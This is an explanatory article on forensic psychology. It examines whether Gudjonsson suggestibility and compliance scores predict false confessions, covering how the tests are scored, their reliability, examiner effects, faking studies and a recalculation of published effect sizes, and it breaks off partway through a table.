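# Do suggestibility scores predict false confessions?

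## What the suggestibility and compliance scales measure

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept misleading questions and to change answers under pressure in an interview. Psychologists usually measure it with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (GSS), a test involving memory and questioning that the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed in the 1980s. It has two parallel forms, GSS 1 and GSS 2. A separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale (GCS), measures compliance, the tendency to go along with others to please them or avoid conflict, without believing what one agrees to. Defence lawyers and courts use both scales when a defendant claims to have made a false confession, meaning that they admitted to an act they did not commit.

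Suppose a person confesses to a burglary but later retracts the confession, and a psychologist reports that they have a high GSS score. The score should lower a judge's or juror's confidence in the confession only to the extent that high scores are more common among people who confess falsely than among people who confess truthfully.

Experts disagree about whether the test is worth giving. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers et al., 2021) describes the Dutch case of Kim V., whose two small children died of stab wounds in 2006. She denied killing them, confessed after several long interrogations, and soon withdrew the confession, saying she had made it so she could attend the children's cremation. A court acquitted her in 2007. The prosecution appealed, and the appellate court appointed three expert witnesses, who disagreed about whether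 her suggestibility was relevant.

British appeal courts have been more willing to accept evidence of psychological vulnerability, which includes low intelligence and mental illness as well as suggestibility and compliance. In *Psychological vulnerabilities during police interviews*, Gudjonsson (2010) reviewed 34 disputed-confession cases in which these courts quashed convictions between 1989 and 2009, and judged that such vulnerability was the main ground in 23. Gudjonsson developed the test and has also been a leading expert in the cases that established its reputation, having worked on 28 of these 34. Even so, he calls these traits "risk factors" rather than definitive markers of unreliability, and he warns against using a high score to attack admissions made without any police suggestion or pressure.

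### A GSS session, step by step

The examiner reads out a short story and asks the person to repeat everything they remember. The examiner counts how many of the story's 40 items the person recalls and how many details they distort or invent. About 50 minutes later, usually after taking another test, the person recalls the story again.

The examiner then asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of which are misleading because they suggest something the story did not contain. After the person has answered all 20, the examiner says firmly that they have made a number of errors and must answer the questions again, this time trying to be more accurate. The examiner says this to everyone, even a person who got every question right, and then repeats the same 20 questions.

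*The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson and Giostra, 2024) describes the scoring. Yield is the number of misleading questions the person accepts in the first round, from 0 to 15. Shift is the number of answers, out of all 20, that the person clearly changes after hearing about the errors, from 0 to 20. Total Suggestibility is the sum of the two, from 0 to 35. Examiners also count the misleading questions accepted in the second round (Yield 2), but don't include them in the total.

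An invented example with five questions shows how the counting works. The whole story is that a woman called Ruth comes out of a library, finds her green bicycle gone and reports the theft to a police officer.

| Question | First answer | Answer after the criticism | Yield | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the bicycle green? (fair) | Yes | No | – | 1 |
| Did the thief cut the lock with pliers or a saw? | Pliers | A saw | 1 | 1 |
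| Was Ruth's husband with her? | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Did the officer raise his voice? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Did it start to rain? | The story didn't mention rain | The story didn't mention rain | 0 | 0 |

This person has a Yield of 2, a Shift of 3 and a Total of 5. Shift counts changed answers, whatever the direction of the change. The bicycle answer went from right to wrong, but a change from wrong to right would also have added a point, as did the swap of one imaginary tool for another. Two people can therefore reach the same Total in very different ways. Someone who accepts 12 misleading questions and then changes almost no answers scores about 13, as does someone who accepts almost none at first and then abandons a dozen correct answers when criticised. A report that gives only the Total doesn't show the court which pattern produced it.

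A raw score also means little without a comparison group. Gudjonsson and Giostra gave the GSS 2 to 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15. Their average scores were 7.5 for Yield, 5.5 for Shift and 13.1 for Total, so accepting half of the misleading questions is typical at that age.

### The compliance questionnaire

The GCS is a questionnaire, with no story or interrogator. The person reads 20 statements about themselves, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured", and marks each one true or false. The score is the number of compliant answers.

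The GSS records how a person responds when the examiner applies a little pressure, whereas the GCS relies on what people report about their usual behaviour, and so on their self-knowledge, their understanding of the statements and their honesty. Gudjonsson and Giostra left out children with an IQ below 80 because the GCS, unlike the GSS, takes a reasonable level of intelligence to understand.

In a criminal case, honesty is the bigger worry, since a defendant who has withdrawn a confession has a reason to look easily led. *Further data on interrogative suggestibility and compliance scores following instructed malingering* reports an experiment with 90 people in three groups. The experimenters told one group to give in to leading questions so as to look suggestible, told another to be compliant with the examiner, and gave the third the standard instructions. Only one of the two faking instructions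 raised the total GSS score, and only modestly. Neither changed the separate Yield and Shift scores. Both faking groups, however, had highly elevated GCS scores. A defendant's high GCS score therefore needs other supporting evidence, such as accounts from people who knew the defendant before the arrest. The GSS was harder to fake in this experiment, though a defendant who has read about how the test works might fake it more successfully than these volunteers did.

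The two scores overlap only partly. In the first validation study of the GCS, which had 119 adult participants, compliance correlated at 0.40 with Yield, 0.53 with Shift and 0.55 with the Total, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Compliance and the Total therefore shared about 30% of their variation (0.55 squared). Among the Italian children, by contrast, compliance correlated more strongly with Yield (0.50) than with Shift (0.17). This is hard to reconcile with the view that Yield is the part of the GSS that reflects belief and Shift the part that reflects giving way.

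### Why a high scorer might confess

The standard account of such an interview comes from a model that Gudjonsson and Clark published in 1986. They treat suggestibility as part of a closed conversation between two people, in which one asks a question that carries a suggestion and the other accepts it and answers accordingly. Acceptance depends on the person being uncertain of the right answer, trusting the questioner enough not to suspect a trap, and believing that they ought to know, which rules out "I don't know" as a reply. They then have little to go on except the answer contained in the question. Criticism makes acceptance more likely by increasing their uncertainty.

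People differ in how they cope with this. *The relationship between coping strategies and interrogative suggestibility* (2001) highlights the importance the model gives to coping strategies. A person who checks each question against memory should resist suggestion better than one who gives plausible answers to get through the interview.

Trust in the examiner became a central issue in a famous English appeal. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, recounts how Engin Raghip, one of three men convicted of murdering a police officer in Tottenham, had an average GSS 1 score when a defence expert tested him before trial in 1987. In 1988 Gudjonsson tested Raghip on both forms of the scale, 11 days apart, and found him abnormally suggestible on each. The Court of Appeal rejected Raghip's application that December because the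 results conflicted. Gudjonsson then learned that Raghip had been very suspicious of the first expert and annoyed by him, which the expert confirmed, and went on to publish research on how suspicion and anger affect the score. The Home Secretary sent the case back to the court, which quashed the conviction in 1991. The explanation fits the model well, but it came after the fact, from one of the two experts whose results conflicted. If mistrust can lower a score to average, an average score does little to rule out high suggestibility unless somebody knows how the person felt about the examiner.

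It is also difficult to generalize from the test to a police interview. People taking the GSS are unsure because they heard a story about strangers once, an hour ago, whereas suspects normally know whether they stabbed somebody. Under the model, suggestibility should therefore matter mostly when a suspect's memory is already doubtful or the questioning makes it so. Questioning made Stephen Miller, one of the "Cardiff Three", doubt his memory. Officers challenged his account more than 300 times in almost 13 hours of interviews, recorded on 19 tapes. By the seventh tape, still angry and distressed, he had begun to accept that drugs had affected his memory and that he might have been at the scene of the murder, and he later confessed falsely.

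Gudjonsson defines compliance as going along with a request "for some immediate instrumental gain". Compliant suspects may have no doubt about where they were that night, but they agree with the police so that the interview will end.

The GSS can also pick up compliance, because a person can accept a misleading question just to please the examiner. Gudjonsson and Giostra acknowledge that some Yield answers may come about this way, and their data suggest that answers and beliefs can differ widely. When they asked the schoolchildren to recall the story again a week later, children who had accepted an average of 7.5 misleading suggestions repeated an average of 0.7 of them. The children also recalled only about a quarter of the true items, so they may still have believed some of the false details they left out. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a Yield score as a count of false memories.

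### Three types of false confession

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three types, and researchers still use the division. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version.

A voluntary false confession comes without pressure from the police. About 200 people confessed to kidnapping the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932, and in 2006 John Mark Karr volunteered a detailed account of killing JonBenét Ramsey, a child whose murder remains unsolved. Some people confess because they want notoriety or punishment, and others because they cannot tell fantasy from fact. Perhaps the most common motive is to protect the real offender. There is no reason to expect the GSS to predict these confessions, since nobody has asked a leading question. The GCS might have some bearing on confessions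 that shield a friend, because researchers have linked it to peer pressure and to taking the blame for others.

In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows that they are innocent but gives in to get or escape something, for example to sleep, go home or make a telephone call. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations, retracted their confessions at once, and were exonerated 13 years later. Kim V.'s confession would also be of this type if her explanation is true. Compliance ought to predict this type of confession, but the GCS, which measures compliance, is the easier of the two scales to fake.

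An internalized false confession is one that the suspect comes to believe, at least for a time. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dying in 1973. The police told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the test was infallible. He first said that the test was giving him doubts, then hours later that it looked as though he had done it. Later still, he described slashing her throat with a razor, which he had by then come to "remember". Suggestibility should matter most in confessions of this kind, and Otgaar and colleagues describe how it could. Under repeated suggestive questioning, a suspect starts to imagine how the crime might have happened. The imagined scene becomes more detailed, and the suspect eventually mistakes it for a memory of something seen. People who already distrust their own memory are more vulnerable to this. Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith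 named the condition memory distrust syndrome in 1982.

The theory predicts that compliance will correlate with compliant false confessions and suggestibility with internalized ones. Neither should have much to do with voluntary false confessions, such as those made by people who want to be famous. A study that groups all three types together will tend to understate any relation. Individual cases also don't fit the types neatly, since a suspect's belief in their own guilt can come and go within one interrogation. For that reason, the researchers Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer the term "persuaded" to "internalized".

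### Which confessions count as false

Research on these scales uses several labels for confessions that are easy to confuse. A retracted confession is one the person later withdrew, whether it was true or false. A disputed confession is one that somebody contests in court, perhaps because it is untrue, because of how the police obtained it, or because the defendant denies making it. A maintained confession is one the person still stands by. *The Psychology of Interrogations and Confessions* (Gudjonsson, 2003) treats false, retracted and disputed confessions separately, which is important because only "false" describes what happened at the scene of the crime.

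A sample of retracted confessions will include some true confessions and miss many false ones. A guilty suspect may retract a true confession after talking to a lawyer or thinking about the sentence, and an innocent suspect may never retract a false one. *The Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin and Gudjonsson, 2004) reports on a group of Icelandic college students who said they had once confessed falsely to the police. Of these, 60% had done it to protect somebody else. Such confessions were seldom retracted, so the authorities often never learned that they were false.

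Researchers have not always distinguished false confessors from alleged false confessors, who say that a past confession was false, usually without independent proof. The earliest comparison of GSS scores, Gudjonsson's 1984 study, included 12 "false confessors" and 8 deniers. The 12 had retracted their confessions. Some or all of them may have been innocent, but a retraction does not establish that as DNA evidence can, so "alleged false confessors" would be a more exact name for them.

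### Predicting a confession, and measuring a difference

A score that predicts false confessions has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts an outcome measured separately and ideally later. In a full test, psychologists would give the GSS and GCS to a large number of suspects before police questioning, record who confessed, and then work out which confessions were false from evidence independent of the scores and the suspects' own claims. Kassin and Gudjonsson describe a study that covered the first part of this. Clinical psychologists assessed more than 170 suspects at two English police stations before their interviews. The researchers then compared the suspects who confessed with those who denied the offence, but did not separate true confessions from false ones.

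Most other studies of real suspects test people after the event, sometimes years later. A difference in scores found this way is still evidence, but it could have more than one cause. Conviction and prison may have changed how a person responds to authority. A solicitor may have asked for the assessment because the client seemed easily led, which would make the people tested more likely to score high in the first place. And a person whose appeal depends on seeming vulnerable has a reason to appear vulnerable when tested, especially on the GCS.

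To compare the results of different studies, Otgaar and colleagues took the figures that the original researchers had published and calculated Cohen's *d* from them. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around a group's average, and pooling combines the figures for the two groups. Dividing by it puts tests with different scales on a common footing. The Italian schoolchildren provide an example. The 271 younger children, aged 10 to 12, had an average Yield of 8.14 with a standard deviation of 3.43, and the 183 older ones averaged 6.93 with a standard deviation of 3.60. The means differ by 1.21 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 3.5, so

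*d* = (8.14 − 6.93) / 3.5 ≈ 0.35,

which agrees, give or take rounding, with the 0.34 that Gudjonsson and Giostra report. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Labels such as "large" can mislead a reader who has one person to judge. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen younger child will outscore a randomly chosen older child about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. For a "large" effect of 0.8, the figure is about 71. The formula also doesn't include when people were tested, so the same *d* of 0.8 could come from scores collected before an interrogation or ten years into a sentence.

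## How precise one person's score is

A psychologist's report on a defendant usually rests on one score from one session. The court needs to know how different that score might have been with another scorer, set of questions, day or examiner. Psychologists call the consistency of a measurement its reliability, and usually express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 1 means no random error.

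### Scorers, questions and forms

Scorers agree closely when they mark the same answers. Bain's doctoral thesis, *Measuring Interrogative Suggestibility* (2002), describes two checks. In one, two people independently scored the GSS 1 answers of 57 juveniles with behavioural problems, and their scores correlated at 0.949 to 0.994. In the other, three experienced raters scored the GSS 2, with agreement of 0.989 to 0.996. Both checks tested only the scoring, though, and a person might give different answers next time.

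Internal consistency, a more demanding check, is whether people who accept one misleading question also tend to accept the others. Psychologists usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. In Gudjonsson's original work on the GSS 1, with 195 people, alpha was 0.77 for Yield and 0.67 for Shift. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.43 for Yield and 0.66 for Shift among 560 students who took the test in writing.

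The low coefficient for Yield, 0.43, is probably due largely to the online format. The students could read the story as slowly and as often as they liked, and could pick "I do not know" from a list of answers. They accepted only 1.4 of the 15 misleading questions on average, and hardly anyone accepted the third question. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, a test has few differences between people to measure. The 0.43 is therefore weak evidence of how reliable Yield is in a face-to-face session, but it shows that a reliability coefficient applies to a test as given to a particular group. For use in court, a coefficient from suspects would be better than one from students.

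*Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale* (Drake and Egan, 2015) reports on 691 staff and students at a British university who completed the compliance questionnaire. Alpha was 0.71 for men and 0.73 for women, in line with the 0.71 to 0.75 of earlier studies. The three clusters of statements that Gudjonsson had found when he developed the scale with 164 people fitted the new data poorly. The women's answers fell best into four clusters and the men's into three, and only one cluster was broadly similar in both sexes. A man and a woman with the same GCS score may therefore be compliant in different ways.

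A person who takes the same GSS form twice will remember the first session, so researchers can instead compare the person's scores on the GSS 1 and GSS 2. Gudjonsson did this with people who had taken both forms, and Bain reports that all the correlations were "highly significant", although those for Shift were consistently lower than those for Yield. A correlation that chance is very unlikely to have produced can still be too weak to fix one person's score with any precision.

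### The margin of error around a score

Test theory treats a score as the sum of two parts: a true score, which is the average the person would get over endless equivalent tests, and a random error. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that error:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation for Total Suggestibility on the GSS 2 is 5.3 points in the general population. If the reliability were 0.75, the standard error would be 5.3 × √0.25, or about 2.65 points. A 95% band would then extend 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of a person's score.

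That 0.75 is only an illustration, but a better estimate can be calculated from the original GSS 1 figures. The encyclopedia article *Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* gives SDs of 3.0 for Yield, 2.7 for Shift and 4.3 for the Total in the sample of 195. The error variance (the square of the standard error) is 3.0² × 0.23 = 2.07 for Yield and 2.7² × 0.33 = 2.41 for Shift. If the two errors are independent, the error variance of the Total is the sum of these variances, 4.48. The standard error of the Total is then √4.48, or about 2.1 points, and its reliability is 1 − 4.48/4.3², or 0.76. The table shows the same calculation for the German students.

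| Score | Sample | Reliability | SD | Standard error | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, GSS 1 | 195 people, original study | 0.77 | 3.0 | 1.4 | ± 2.8 |
| Shift, GSS 1 | same | 0.67 | 2.7 | 1.6 | ± 3.0 |
| Total, GSS 1 | same | 0.76 (calculated) | 4.3 | 2.1 | ± 4.1 |
| Yield, online GSS 1 | 560 German students | 0.43 | 1.4 | 1.0 | ± 2.0 |
| Shift, online GSS 1 | same | 0.66 | 2.1 | 1.2 | ± 2.4 |
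| Total, online GSS 1 | same | 0.69 (calculated) | 2.8 | 1.6 | ± 3.1 |
| GCS, men | 250 staff and students | 0.71 | 1 SD | 0.54 SD | ± 1.1 SD |
| GCS, women | 441 staff and students | 0.73 | 1 SD | 0.52 SD | ± 1.0 SD |

Suppose a defendant has a Total of 16 on the GSS 1. The average in the original sample was 8.5, so if scores follow a bell curve, about 96% of people would score below 16. The band around the defendant's score runs from about 12 to 20. About 79% of people would score below 12, and more than 99% would score below 20. The defendant is very probably more suggestible than average, but may or may not be exceptionally suggestible.

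A very high score is more likely to be too high than too low. The usual correction multiplies the score's distance from the average by the test's reliability. With an average of 8.5 and a reliability of 0.76, a score of 16 becomes 8.5 + 0.76 × 7.5, or about 14. This matters when lawyers put forward the clients who scored highest.

The real margin is probably wider than the one in the table. The first answer to each misleading question counts towards both Yield and Shift, so their errors cannot be fully independent. More importantly, alpha comes from a single session, so it reflects how closely answers to the different questions correlate, but not how scores vary with the person's mood that day or with who gave the test.

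### Should Yield and Shift be added together?

Shift is the weaker of the two part-scores, and its critics attribute this to how it is constructed. Gignac and Powell (2009) object to measuring suggestibility with a composite that relies on a difference score (*A psychometric evaluation of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales*).

A difference score compares two measurements, each with its own error. Suppose that the first-round and second-round scores each have a reliability of 0.75, have equal SDs and correlate at 0.60. If one is subtracted from the other, the reliability of the result is

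(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.38.

Subtracting one round's score from the other removes most of what the two scores share, which is largely real differences between people, and keeps the errors of both. Shift counts changed answers in either direction, so this formula does not give its actual reliability. Errors in both rounds still affect Shift, though, because a careless answer in either round can create a change. The same encyclopedia article reports that critics call the reliability of Shift "unacceptably low", and gives this as a possible reason why Shift has failed to show theoretically meaningful correlations with outside measures.

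The second complaint is that the Total, which is the sum of Yield and Shift, has no single meaning if the two measure different things. Yield and Shift correlated at only 0.24 for men and 0.15 for women in Gudjonsson's early data, and at 0.35 among the German students.

Gudjonsson regards the separation between Yield (giving way to leading questions) and Shift (changing answers under pressure) as a strength. He ran factor analyses, which group test items that vary together, on the answers of 195 people to the GSS 1 and 129 people to the GSS 2. Both times the misleading questions formed one group and the changed answers another, as he expected if the two tendencies are distinct. Hein and colleagues also found separate Yield and Shift factors. Gudjonsson wrote in 1992 that suggestibility and compliance "can be reliably measured, at least in adults", though he accepted that mood and anxiety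 can affect both markedly.

The factor analyses give a good reason to report two scores but no reason to add them. A better defence of the Total is that it is more reliable than Shift alone (0.76 against 0.67 in the calculation above) and that two separate weaknesses might both add to a suspect's risk of confessing falsely. That would justify the sum if both parts predicted false confessions about equally well, which has to be tested with evidence about confessions. Hein and colleagues also found a problem with Shift, whose items related to the underlying factor differently in men and women, and in students in Kiel and in Bonn. Reporting Yield and Shift separately, each with its margin of error, avoids most of the dispute.

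### Engin Raghip and the examiner's manner

Engin Raghip's suggestibility score was average in 1987. When Gudjonsson tested him in 1988, he scored abnormally high on both forms of the test. Gudjonsson attributed the 1987 score to Raghip's suspicion of the earlier examiner.

Random error alone is an unlikely explanation. When the same person takes two equivalent tests, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 3 points for the Total. The two scores should differ by more than 6 points only about once in 20 times. If "abnormally high" means the top 5% of the original sample, it begins at about 15.6, roughly 7 points above the average. A gap of that size could arise by chance, but the second high score makes that less likely.

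Independent evidence also supports Gudjonsson's explanation. In his 1989 research, people who became suspicious of the experimenter or angry were less suggestible. Bain reports that some defendants in that work scored very differently on two occasions, and that their higher scores were associated with moderate rapport and cooperation. The encyclopedia article reports a similar result from Pires's 2014 study of 40 Portuguese prisoners, in which those with a negative attitude to the examiner tended to be less suggestible.

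An unpleasant examiner can also push scores up. Bain tested 55 adults, mostly first-year psychology students, on the GSS 1. With 29 of them she smiled, chatted and leaned back. With the other 26 she leaned forward, looked mildly annoyed and spoke only to give curt instructions. She delivered the criticism between the two rounds firmly to both groups. The participants noticed the difference in her manner, with the first group rating her friendliness 4.3 on a five-point scale and the second rating it 2.6.

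The average Total was 6.6 in the friendly group and 8.9 in the abrupt group. Most of the gap came from Shift, which rose from 2.5 to 4.0, while the small rise in Yield could easily have been due to chance. An abrupt examiner added 2.3 points to the average Total, slightly more than the standard error of a single score.

Bain expected teenagers to react more strongly, and repeated the experiment with pupils aged 15 and 16. This time the difference went the other way, with an average Total of 10.2 under the friendly examiner and 8.7 under the abrupt one, but it was not statistically significant. The abrupt group did accept significantly fewer misleading questions over the two rounds. Bain suggests that pupils called out of lessons may have seen the session as a test of ability and tried harder. The abrupt group had also remembered more of the story, 20 items against about 17, which may account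 for part of the difference.

In an earlier study using the GSS 2, James Baxter and Julian Boon varied only how the examiner delivered the criticism. As the examiner's manner went from friendly to firm to stern, people changed more answers and accepted more misleading questions in the second round, but the Total did not differ significantly. Gudjonsson instructs examiners to be firm, which they may interpret differently.

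Such differences may partly explain why averages vary so much between research teams. Hein and colleagues list three studies that gave the GSS 1 face to face to German students, with average Totals of 6.5, 9.1 and 9.2. A student who scored 12 would be above about 91% of people by the norms of the first study, but only about 73% by those of the third. The teams may have differed in other ways too, but an expert's choice of norms can change the conclusion drawn from the same score. Bain recommends that anyone who plans to use the scales first run practice sessions and check that their results come close to the published norms.

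All this makes Gudjonsson's account of Raghip believable, but it also makes the test harder to rely on. Defendants have good reason to be wary of an expert, especially one working for the prosecution, so mistrust may lower many scores, while a brusque examiner may raise others. In the Gudjonsson and Clark model, criticism makes most people less sure of themselves but makes some more suspicious and resistant. The model therefore allows for both outcomes and can be used to explain almost any pair of conflicting scores after the event.

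The agreement between the two 1988 scores doesn't settle the matter either. The same examiner obtained both, so anything in his manner that raised one could have raised the other. A third examiner who didn't know the earlier results could have provided a stronger test by retesting Raghip and noting how cooperative he seemed before calculating the score.

The 1991 appeal still succeeded. According to the case summary *Regina v Silcot, Raghip and others*, courts can be more willing to accept expert evidence about a defendant's mental capacity when deciding whether a confession is admissible.

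### Memory for the story

People who remember less of the story tend to score higher. In a study of 160 Icelandic children (*Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary*), those with poorer memory tended to have a higher Total at ages 8, 10 and 12, but not at 6. Gudjonsson has found the same link in adults. According to the encyclopedia article, Pires attributed the prisoners' higher scores to their poorer memory.

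The model predicts this, because a person who has forgotten whether Ruth's husband was at the library has no memory to contradict a question that implies he was. In that sense, memory is part of what the GSS is meant to measure. But forgetting the story can also raise the score of a suspect who remembers the night of the crime clearly. An expert who applied that score to the suspect's confession would then overstate how easily the police could mislead them about that night.

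Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research, describes a 2008 study by Willner of one man with an intellectual disability. His measured suggestibility fell by more than half when the test asked him to recognise details instead of recalling them freely. One man's results can't be used to correct other people's scores, but they do suggest that an expert should look at the recall score, which the GSS session already provides, before interpreting the Total. In the general population, people recall about 21 (SD 7) of the 40 items in the GSS 1 story immediately after hearing it. A high Total alongside normal recall is better evidence of a readiness to give way than the same Total from someone who remembered six items.

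Gudjonsson found that people with lower IQs scored higher on both Yield and Shift, but the relation appears only in groups with a wide range of IQs, and not among people of average intelligence or above. An expert therefore cannot correct a score for IQ by subtracting a fixed number of points for each IQ point.

### Faking a high score

Whether people can fake the GSS depends heavily on what they know about it. In an early experiment, Smith and Gudjonsson simply told people to perform badly. The fakers recalled less of the story than the comparison group but did not score higher for suggestibility. But the comparison was poor because the fakers had an average IQ of about 121 and the comparison group 90, so the comparison group might have scored higher if nobody had faked.

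Bain tested 42 people on both forms and gave half of them a motive closer to a defendant's. An assistant secretly told them to play a suspect who might "get off the hook" by seeming gullible and easily pressured. The fakers' average Yield was 6.5 against 3.6 for the others on the GSS 1, and 5.7 against 3.2 on the GSS 2. Their Shift scores were almost the same as the others' on the GSS 1 (3.0 against 2.9) and only slightly higher on the GSS 2. The fakers had realised that a gullible person accepts suggestions, but not that such a person also changes answers when criticised. Bain proposed that a high Yield with an ordinary Shift could be a sign of faking.

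More explicit instructions have a larger effect. Drake, Lipka and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of cognitive load on faking interrogative suggestibility*, divided 80 students into four groups of 20. They told two of the groups that the interview would contain leading questions and that accepting them would help a suspect to escape punishment. They also gave one faking group and one honest group five digits to hold in mind during each round of questions. The averages were:

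| Group | Yield | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no digits | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Faking, no digits | 9.7 | 3.8 | 13.5 |
| Honest, with digits | 4.4 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Faking, with digits | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.3 |

Among students who had no digits to remember, a few sentences of coaching almost tripled Yield and doubled the Total. The average coached faker would outscore about 90% of people by the general-population norms for the GSS 1. Having to remember digits brought the fakers' Yield down almost to the honest group's level, perhaps because it left them too little attention to spot the leading questions. But their Total stayed higher than the honest group's, so the memory task did not completely remove the effect of faking.

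The digit task might help examiners detect faking, but it would need new norms before anyone could use it on a defendant, because the existing norms were collected under different conditions. Drake and colleagues also caution against treating a high Yield and a low Shift as proof of faking, because some honest people tend to say yes to questions and show the same pattern.

Grabner (2018), in *Assessing Instructed Feigner's Response to the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, got a more reassuring result. He randomly assigned 32 students to fake or to answer honestly, and gave the fakers an incentive. The fakers lowered their recall scores but failed to raise their main suggestibility scores. Grabner concluded that the test resists faking when examiners follow the manual and include enough distracting tasks. Drake and colleagues had left out the usual delay, which may have made faking easier.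 But with only 32 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The GCS is much easier to fake than the GSS, and both groups of fakers in *Further data on interrogative suggestibility and compliance scores* raised their GCS scores sharply. A person filling in the GCS can see what each statement is about and guess the compliant answer without coaching, whereas the GSS is presented as a memory test, which hides its purpose. Within the GSS, Yield is easier to fake than Shift, and Shift is the part that an examiner's manner most often affects, so an expert who defends a high Total needs to rule out both faking and the examiner's influence.

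## Scores of people who retracted their confessions

Between 1984 and 1991, Gudjonsson published four studies that compared people who had retracted a confession with other people in criminal cases. The retractors scored higher on suggestibility in all four, and higher on compliance in the three that used the GCS. The size of the difference depended mostly on the comparison group.

### The four comparisons

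Gudjonsson (1984), in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, tested 12 suspects who had retracted their confessions and 8 resisters, suspects who had kept denying the offence despite forensic evidence against them. Both groups averaged about 27 years old. The average Total was 10.5 for the retractors and 3.0 for the resisters. The retractors also had lower IQs, which may explain part of the gap, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the story they recalled. As a group, the retractors were more suggestible than 56 ordinary men Gudjonsson had tested earlier, but some retractors were not particularly suggestible.

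*One hundred alleged false confession cases* (1990) had a much larger sample and a less unusual comparison group. Gudjonsson compared 100 people who had retracted admissions to the police with 104 other people referred for forensic assessment. The alleged false confessors again scored higher on suggestibility, but by only 2.6 points. The two groups also differed in compliance, intelligence and acquiescence, which is the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question.

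Two more studies followed in 1991. One compared 76 alleged false confessors with 38 offenders who were patients and with 15 resisters. The other compared 20 alleged false confessors with 20 resisters who were matched to them in certain other respects, so that those respects could not account for a difference in scores.

The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, as Otgaar and colleagues list them in their 2021 review.

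| Study | Group | People | Total Suggestibility | Compliance (GCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Alleged false confessors | 12 | 10.5 (3.2) | – |
| | Resisters | 8 | 3.0 (2.1) | – |
| 1990 | Alleged false confessors | 100 | 11.4 (5.3) | 14.8 (3.0) |
| | Other forensic cases | 104 | 8.8 (5.7) | 10.8 (4.6) |
| 1991, three groups | Alleged false confessors | 76 | 12.2 (6.0) | 14.9 (3.4) |
| | Offender patients | 38 | 8.6 (6.6) | 11.4 (4.1) |
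| | Resisters | 15 | 4.1 (3.3) | 7.5 (4.2) |
| 1991, matched | Alleged false confessors | 20 | 10.9 (4.8) | 14.3 (3.1) |
| | Resisters | 20 | 3.9 (3.4) | 7.4 (4.1) |

The alleged false confessors had similar averages each time, between 10.5 and 12.2 for suggestibility and between 14.3 and 14.9 for compliance. The comparison groups' averages varied far more. In the three-group study, the 76 alleged false confessors scored 3.6 points above the patients and 8.1 points above the resisters.

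### Why the resisters make the gap so wide

The average Total in the original GSS 1 sample, 8.5, provides a rough comparison. The other forensic cases (8.8) and the offender patients (8.6) scored close to it. The resisters scored at least one standard deviation below it.

The gap between retractors and resisters therefore reflects both high scores among retractors and low scores among resisters. In the matched study, the alleged false confessors scored 2.4 points above the comparison score and the resisters 4.6 points below it, so the resisters' low scores accounted for about two-thirds of the 7-point gap. They accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gap in the 1984 study and a little over half in the three-group study.

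Resisters would be expected to score low, since Gudjonsson chose them because they had withstood police questioning, even when there was forensic evidence against them. Their scores are good evidence that the GSS measures something relevant to police interviews, because people who hold out against detectives also tend to hold out against the examiner. But a court considering a disputed confession already knows that the defendant gave in, and needs to know whether the confession is true. Guilty suspects who confess have given in too. If they score as high as innocent suspects who confess, the test could separate confessors from resisters very well and still be useless for telling a false confession from a true one.

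Matching doesn't solve this problem. It can rule out explanations such as the IQ difference in the 1984 study, but a matched study still compares people who confessed with people who refused to.

The other forensic cases and the offender patients are more useful comparison groups, because Gudjonsson did not choose them for their resistance. The alleged false confessors differed from the forensic cases by 2.6 points in suggestibility and 4.0 in compliance, and from the offender patients by 3.6 and 3.5. These differences are real but much smaller than those with the group chosen for resistance, and the alleged false confessors' scores overlapped widely with those of both groups.

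### The pooled effect, recalculated

Otgaar and colleagues combined these four studies with a fifth, of Icelandic prisoners. They report an average Cohen's *d* of 1.09 for suggestibility (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.43) and 1.28 for compliance (0.90 to 1.66). Both effects are large by the usual convention. Kassin and colleagues cite the two figures in their 2025 review as evidence that these traits increase the risk of a false confession.

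Several of the values that went into the average do not match the means and standard deviations in the review's own table. For suggestibility in the 1990 study, the pooled standard deviation is

√[(99 × 5.3² + 103 × 5.7²) / 202] ≈ 5.51,

so *d* = (11.4 − 8.8) / 5.51 ≈ 0.47. The review gives 0.68. To get 0.68 from a difference of 2.6 points, the pooled standard deviation would have to be about 3.8, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either group and therefore impossible. The next table repeats the calculation for every comparison.

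| Comparison group | People | Suggestibility, printed *d* | Suggestibility, recalculated | Compliance, printed *d* | Compliance, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, resisters | 20 | 2.66 | 2.66 | – | – |
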